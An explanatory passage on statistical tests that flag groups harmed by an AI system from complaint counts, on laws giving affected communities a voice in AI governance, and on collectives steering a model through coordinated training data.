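The administrator sets *α* (alpha), the acceptable chance of ever wrongly flagging any group, at 10 per cent. For large samples, *C* can be the standard deviation of a single report, which is 0.3 in this example. With one group and *β* = 1, the bar is 21.1, so 22 complaints are just enough. If the administrator tests eight groups, the bar rises to 22.7, and 22 complaints are no longer enough. A stricter version, valid for samples of any size, sets *C* at 0.5 and requires more than 28.5 complaints even for a single group.

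Their other test works like a bet. In a simplified form, the administrator starts with an imaginary €1 and multiplies it by 1.9 whenever a speaker complains and by 0.9 whenever anyone else does. If speakers file exactly their 10 per cent share of complaints, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. The chance that the money ever reaches €10 is then at most 10 per cent. After 22 complaints from speakers and 78 from others, the €1 would have become about €366, which is above both the €10 needed when testing one group and the €80 needed when testing eight. The actual test adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

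### When some people complain more readily

All these calculations concern complaints, and the administrator wants to know about harm. Three different situations could lie behind the figures, assuming the insurer has 2,000 customers who speak the language and 18,000 who don't:

| Situation | Speakers wrongly surcharged | Others wrongly surcharged | Complaints from speakers | Complaints from others |
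|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speakers fare worse, and all complain equally readily** | 440 (22%) | 1,560 (8.7%) | 22 (5% of those surcharged) | 78 (5%) |
| **All fare the same, but speakers complain more readily** | 200 (10%) | 1,800 (10%) | 22 (11%) | 78 (4.3%) |
| **Speakers fare worse, but complain less readily** | 400 (20%) | 1,800 (10%) | 10 (2.5%) | 90 (5%) |

In the second situation, the test would flag an insurer that treats everyone alike, which could happen if the emigrants' association had urged its members to complain. In the third, speakers are twice as likely as others to suffer a wrongful surcharge, yet file exactly their share of complaints. This could happen if the complaint form were available only in the national language, or if speakers were ashamed of the illness the insurer has guessed they have.

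Dai and colleagues deal with this by making the assumption explicit. Let *b* be the group's number of complaints per harm, divided by the average for all users. The group's risk of harm, relative to the average, is then

*relative risk = (μ / μ₀) / b*.

The speakers file 2.2 times as many complaints as their share of customers would predict. If they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average customer to complain when harmed, their risk of harm is at least 1.76 times the average (2.2 / 1.25). If they are 2.2 times as likely to complain when harmed, their risk is no higher than average.

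A regulator cannot estimate *b* from complaints alone. It could ask a random sample of customers whether they had a surcharge and whether they complained or, better, count the surcharges in the insurer's records. An unusual number of complaints is a good reason to demand those records, but a normal number is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from a US government database that accepts them from patients, health workers and manufacturers. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set *β* at 2 and processed the reports in the order they arrived.

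All three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 69 reports, which corresponds to dates between 22 February and 28 March 2021. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month regulators authorised the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. Later research confirmed that young men had the highest risk, so the tests found the right groups, possibly sooner than the original studies did.

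However, the researchers knew which illness to look for. They argue that doctors' case reports in early 2021 would have led an administrator to check for myocarditis, but someone running a database for a new AI system may have no similar clue about which harm to look for.

Their second experiment combined real 2019 mortgage decisions from three large US lenders with simulated complaints. An applicant counted as harmed if refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and the test covered 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. When applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports at *β* = 1.2. The first group it flagged suffered the harm 1.7 times as often as the average applicant. At *β* = 1.8, the test needed more than 16,000 reports.

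When applicants with worse finances complained most, alarms came sooner but usually pointed to groups with less severe harm. In one such set of simulations, using the large-sample test, the first group flagged had on average only 5 per cent more risk than the whole population, so an administrator who acted on that alarm would have investigated the wrong group.

### Harms that the count would miss

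The tests detect harm sooner in large groups than in small ones with the same relative risk, so harm to a community of 10,000 may go undetected for longer. They also compare users with one another, so, like the fairness measures, they can miss a spelling change that affects every keyboard user equally. The developer could compare hill users with coastal users, or one version of the keyboard with the next. Dai and colleagues suggest a similar approach for medicines, where a group could be everyone who received the same batch.

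People the model describes may never use it, and those who don't are missing from the reference population. People also can't tick a box for a group they don't know they belong to, such as speakers with the shortened vowel. An investigator could ask complainants for permission to analyse their recordings and look for a shared feature. The investigator should then test any such feature on new complaints, because a search through enough features will always turn up something that the first hundred people share by chance.

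Even clear evidence helps only if someone can use it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch city's public register of algorithms with eight participants from the city's staff, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices. The study focused on a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The participants identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including people's inability to contest a wrong decision.

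De Troya and colleagues point out that people can recognise an injustice without technical or legal knowledge, but often need such knowledge to get it put right. In the Netherlands, a municipal ombudsman can investigate independently, and the city has to cooperate. An office like that would be a good place to keep the complaints database, since neither the insurer nor the developer would control it.

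### Laws that bring in affected groups

An ombudsman acts for people after something has gone wrong. Lawmakers have also begun to give affected groups a part in decisions about AI. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) traces this change through US and EU law. In an early example, protests against a mass surveillance plan led Oakland, California, to create a privacy commission. At least six of its nine members must live in the city. In Seattle, five of the seven members of a similar working group must represent organisations that serve communities with a history of heavy surveillance.

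The main provisions they discuss vary a good deal in force:

| Provision | What it offers affected people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 35(9)** | An organisation assessing risky data processing should seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives | Applies since 2018; official guidance accepts a survey |
| **GDPR, Article 80** | A non-profit body can complain or seek compensation for people who authorise it | Applies since 2018 |
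| **EU AI Act, Article 27** | Some users of high-risk systems must assess the risks to affected groups; consulting those groups is optional | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| **Colorado and Washington laws on facial recognition** | State agencies must hold at least three community meetings before using it | Enacted by early 2025 |
| **California rules on risk assessment** | Businesses may consult consumers or groups that represent them | Draft in November 2024 |
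| **NIST AI Risk Management Framework** | Companies should let affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes | Voluntary guidance |
| **President Biden's order on AI** | Federal agencies should consult community organisations | Rescinded by early 2025 |

The US entries describe the position when the article appeared, so anyone relying on them should check the current text. The date for Article 27 changed under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postpones the duties in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 27. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS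 also gives in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

At the end of 2026, companies in the EU do not yet have to carry out the assessment that might have involved affected groups. The Act's articles on individual complaints, in Chapter IX, were not postponed, but a complaint is of limited use while most of the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### What participation usually amounts to

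Kaminski and Malgieri also catalogue the choices lawmakers make, such as whom to include. Some laws mention civil society organisations, others mention "impacted" groups in general, and a few specifically mention marginalised communities. Unusually, Colorado's facial recognition law defines such a community, partly by whether more than 40 per cent of its households have low incomes or belong to minorities. Few laws explain what it means to represent a group, so in practice a company or agency often decides.

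Methods of consultation range from surveys and focus groups to public meetings and permanent task forces. A group may comment on a single system or on general policy. Commenting on policy has a wider effect for the same effort, which matters to a small organisation that receives ten requests for comment a month. Laws can require a company to list whom it consulted, or to explain why it consulted nobody, as an early California draft would have done.

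Most of these provisions are weak. They typically encourage consultation "where appropriate", and Kaminski and Malgieri know of none that obliges a company to follow the advice it gets or that explicitly funds affected groups to take part. Kaminski concludes in *Voices In, Voices Out* that none of the laws she examines does enough to give these groups the information and expertise they need.

Kaminski and Malgieri attribute the weakness to an odd alliance. Campaigners wanted communities to control technology, including by refusing it, while regulators wanted companies to manage their own risks with little supervision. Both could support "stakeholder participation", but the laws mostly followed the regulators' version of it.

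Their example of the consequences is Colorado's AI Act. If a community objects to a system during a company's risk assessment and the company carries on, it still has a defence against action by the state's attorney general because it has followed the NIST framework. Neither the public nor legislators may ever learn of the objection.

### A group right to contest

Kaminski and Malgieri's remedy starts with calling the people an AI system affects rights-holders instead of stakeholders. A company can weigh a stakeholder's interests against its own and those of many other parties. But people affected by AI often have rights at stake, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which they can ask courts and regulators to enforce. The GDPR already lets individuals contest certain automated decisions, and Kaminski and Malgieri want groups to be able to use such rights together.

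They suggest several ways for groups to contest a system. If enough people contested its decisions, the company would have to notify the regulator, assess the risks again and perhaps redesign the system. If even more people did, the system could be recalled. Alternatively, a single representative challenge could reopen the decisions made about a whole group. They add that a lack of challenges should never count as proof that a system is safe, much as silence is weak evidence of consent.

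A group right would serve the surcharged speakers better than an individual right, which requires each of the 400 to suspect the insurer, find the form and argue her own case. An ombudsman with the complaint figures could instead ask the regulator to review all 400 decisions at once. If the law required objections from 5 per cent of all customers, however, 1,000 people would have to object, which is half of the 2,000 speakers but under 6 per cent of the 18,000 other customers. A threshold set as a share of the affected group would be fairer to a minority.

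#### Who may bring the challenge

Someone has to exercise a group's right on its behalf. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a non-profit body generally needs a mandate from individuals to act for them. Speakers who know about their surcharge can give one, but people with the shortened vowel don't know they have anything to contest. If a challenger had to represent them, the right would be useless to those who most need it.

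It would be better to let any qualified public-interest body bring a challenge if it has evidence of a shared harm, such as a positive result from the complaint test. Because the group has not authorised the body to act for it, the body could demand a review but could not settle the case or waive anyone's claim.

#### When members want different things

A review of all 400 decisions could also reopen some that benefit the people concerned. If the insurer's model wrongly put a speaker in a cheaper category, a new decision might raise her premium even though she never complained. Similarly, a recall could deprive emigrants of health warnings they value.

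The rules could let individuals keep a favourable decision and opt out of any review. That would resolve the premium case but not the recall, because the insurer cannot withdraw the model and keep running it for those who like it. In a recall, the regulator has to compare the harms. A serious harm to people who never agreed to the model should usually outweigh the loss of a convenience, though perhaps not the loss of a warning that saves lives. Kaminski and Malgieri note that data cooperatives, which the EU's Data Governance Act provides for, might help members settle such disagreements, but a cooperative can only do this for people who have joined.

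#### Capture by organised groups

Kaminski and Malgieri concede that strong powers for affected groups could let wealthier groups shape policy at the expense of more vulnerable ones. The complaint test has the same weakness. Suppose speakers have filed 10 of the first 100 complaints, exactly their share. If an organiser persuades 14 more speakers to complain, they will have filed 24 of 114, an excess of 3.9 standard deviations, which is almost as large as in the original example.

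The 14 may have valid complaints, and organising people who were afraid to complain is valuable, so investigators should check the complaints rather than penalise the organiser. They could compare 30 randomly chosen complaints with the insurer's records before anyone orders a recall. Public funding for poorly organised groups would also help. Kaminski and Malgieri recommend it, though they doubt it has much political support.

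### Changing a model by changing its data

If regulators won't act, users may be able to change a model themselves. In algorithmic collective action, people coordinate the data they supply so that a model trained on it behaves as they want. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) describes job applicants who all insert the same formatting tag in their CVs, hoping the model will learn to associate the tag with a sought-after skill.

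The theory comes from Hardt and colleagues. A collective controls a share *a* of the training data and has a target, the model it would like the company to end up with. Training moves the actual model in many small steps. If the collective can choose its data freely at each step, then after *T* steps

*remaining distance to the target ≤ (1 − r)ᵀ × starting distance*,

where *r* grows in proportion to the collective's share of the data. With *r* = 0.01, at most 37 per cent of the distance remains after 100 steps. A collective twice the size would have *r* = 0.02, which leaves at most 13 per cent.

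The "critical mass" is the smallest share of the data with which a collective can achieve a chosen level of success. It depends on the model and the goal. Small collectives are at a steep disadvantage because they must first cancel the pull of everyone else's data. For a collective with a share *a* of the data, this takes a push of *(1 − a)/a* times the average pull of the other data, which is 9 times for a 10 per cent share and 99 times for a 1 per cent share.

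Differential privacy makes it harder for a collective to influence a model through its data. The usual method limits how much any single record can change the model during training, then adds noise. Solanki and colleagues show in theory and in experiments that this reduces a collective's influence. A language developer that uses the technique to protect its contributors therefore also weakens their ability to protest through their data, and should give them another way to object.

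Groups can also interfere with each other. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) analyses several collectives acting on the same model. Suppose hill speakers supply 6 per cent of the keyboard's training data and use an old letter to mark regional spelling, while elders supply 4 per cent and use the same letter to mark standard spelling. The hill speakers' effective lead is only 2 per cent of the data, which the rest of the population's writing may outweigh. If the two groups chose different letters that nobody else used, they would not interfere with each other.

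Battiloro and colleagues confirmed that their guarantees held for models trained on synthetic and US census data. Their main results assume that a collective's original data looks like everyone else's. This is false of hill speakers, who are organising because their spelling is different. The guarantees still hold without that assumption, but they weaken the more the collective differs.

The method has no safeguard against misuse, so a company with enough fake accounts could plant a signal that favours its own products. The method also requires a model that learns from its users. Hill speakers could influence the keyboard by rejecting its standard spellings for a month, provided the developer retrains it on what they write. The insurer's customers could not influence its model this way if it never learns from their calls.
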